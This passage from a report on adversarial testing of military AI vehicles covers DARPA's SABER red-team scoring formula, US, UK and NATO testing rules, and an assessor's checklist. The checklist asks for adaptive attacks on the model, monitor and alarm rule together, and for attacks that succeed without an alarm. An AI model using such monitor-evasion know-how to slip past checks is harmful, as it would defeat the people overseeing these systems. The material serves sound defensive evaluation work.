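$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

$B$ is the vehicle's performance without an attack, and $N$ is its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the three weights $\theta$ add up to 1. A higher $R$ means a more effective red team.

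If the ground vehicle averages 5 metres a second normally and 2 under attack, $P$ is 0.4. With $T$ and $C$ both at 0.5 and equal weights, $R$ is about 2.1. If the red team then cuts $T$ and $C$ to 0.3 without slowing the vehicle further, $R$ rises by 40% to 3.0, which meets SABER's goal for the last experiment. Attacks that need fewer resources are a danger, but an assessor would need to see $P$ separately to know how badly the vehicle performed.

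For the drone, the slides list mission failure rate as the measure under attack. If $N$ were that rate, a more damaging attack would raise $P$ and lower $R$, the reverse of the programme's aim. The formula works if $N$ is the success rate under attack.

SABER does not aim to improve the vehicles' defences, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers. DARPA must approve any publication, and participants in the exercises need a security clearance. The public documents describe the design but give no results. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks to military AI "remain largely unknown". The umbrella attack on commercial drones and the sea trials of Bauza's collision model show that physical tests on real vehicles are possible, but neither was an operation against a defended military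 system.

### What official rules require

The clearest US rule on testing is the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which requires realistic tests showing that these systems work against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It does not cover unarmed platforms such as the scouting drone and the ground sensor. In December 2024, the Pentagon also issued Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

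Three months later, Bastian said that the Pentagon had established phases for cyber testing, from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment, but no equivalent for AI security. No Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams either. A programme could therefore have a general duty to test but no agreed method for doing so.

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has set rules for developing and using AI since November 2024, including rules on testing and security. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use commit its members to testing the safety, security and robustness of military AI throughout its life, but do not specify a particular test. The alliance kept those principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.

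These documents do not appear to set a pass mark for resisting adaptive attacks. They may also have changed since publication, so an assessor in late 2026 should confirm which editions are in force. Writing the tests into the contract is the surest way to get the evidence.

### A checklist for an assessor

| Evidence to ask for | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|
| A list of the attackers covered, with their access and knowledge | The report calls the system "robust" without naming an attacker |
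| Results for the same attacks with every monitor off | The attack barely affects the undefended system |
| The board, power mode, software versions and hash of the tested model file | The tests used a workstation or a full-precision model |
| An adaptive attack on the model, monitor and alarm rule together, by people who did not build them | Only standard or existing attacks appear |
| Success rates as the attack gets stronger and the search gets longer | Weak attacks beat strong ones, or success never reaches 100% without limits |
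| The share of attacks that succeed without an alarm, including the worst case | Only average accuracy or AUC appears |
| Outdoor results by height, angle and light, with a plain board for comparison | The report counts frames instead of passes |
| False alarms per mission, from ordinary video over several kinds of terrain | The rate comes from separate still images |
| Longest run of late frames, peak power and peak temperature during a full-length attack | Only average times on a cool board appear |
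| Mission results with the link cut, the fallback's sensors under attack, and boards designed to cause alarms | The test stops when the alarm sounds |
| Signature, key and start-up checks on a vehicle the testers have taken apart | The tests assume the enemy never has the device |
| A rule for retesting after a model or software update, a change in enemy tactics or the loss of a vehicle | The certificate has no end date or conditions |
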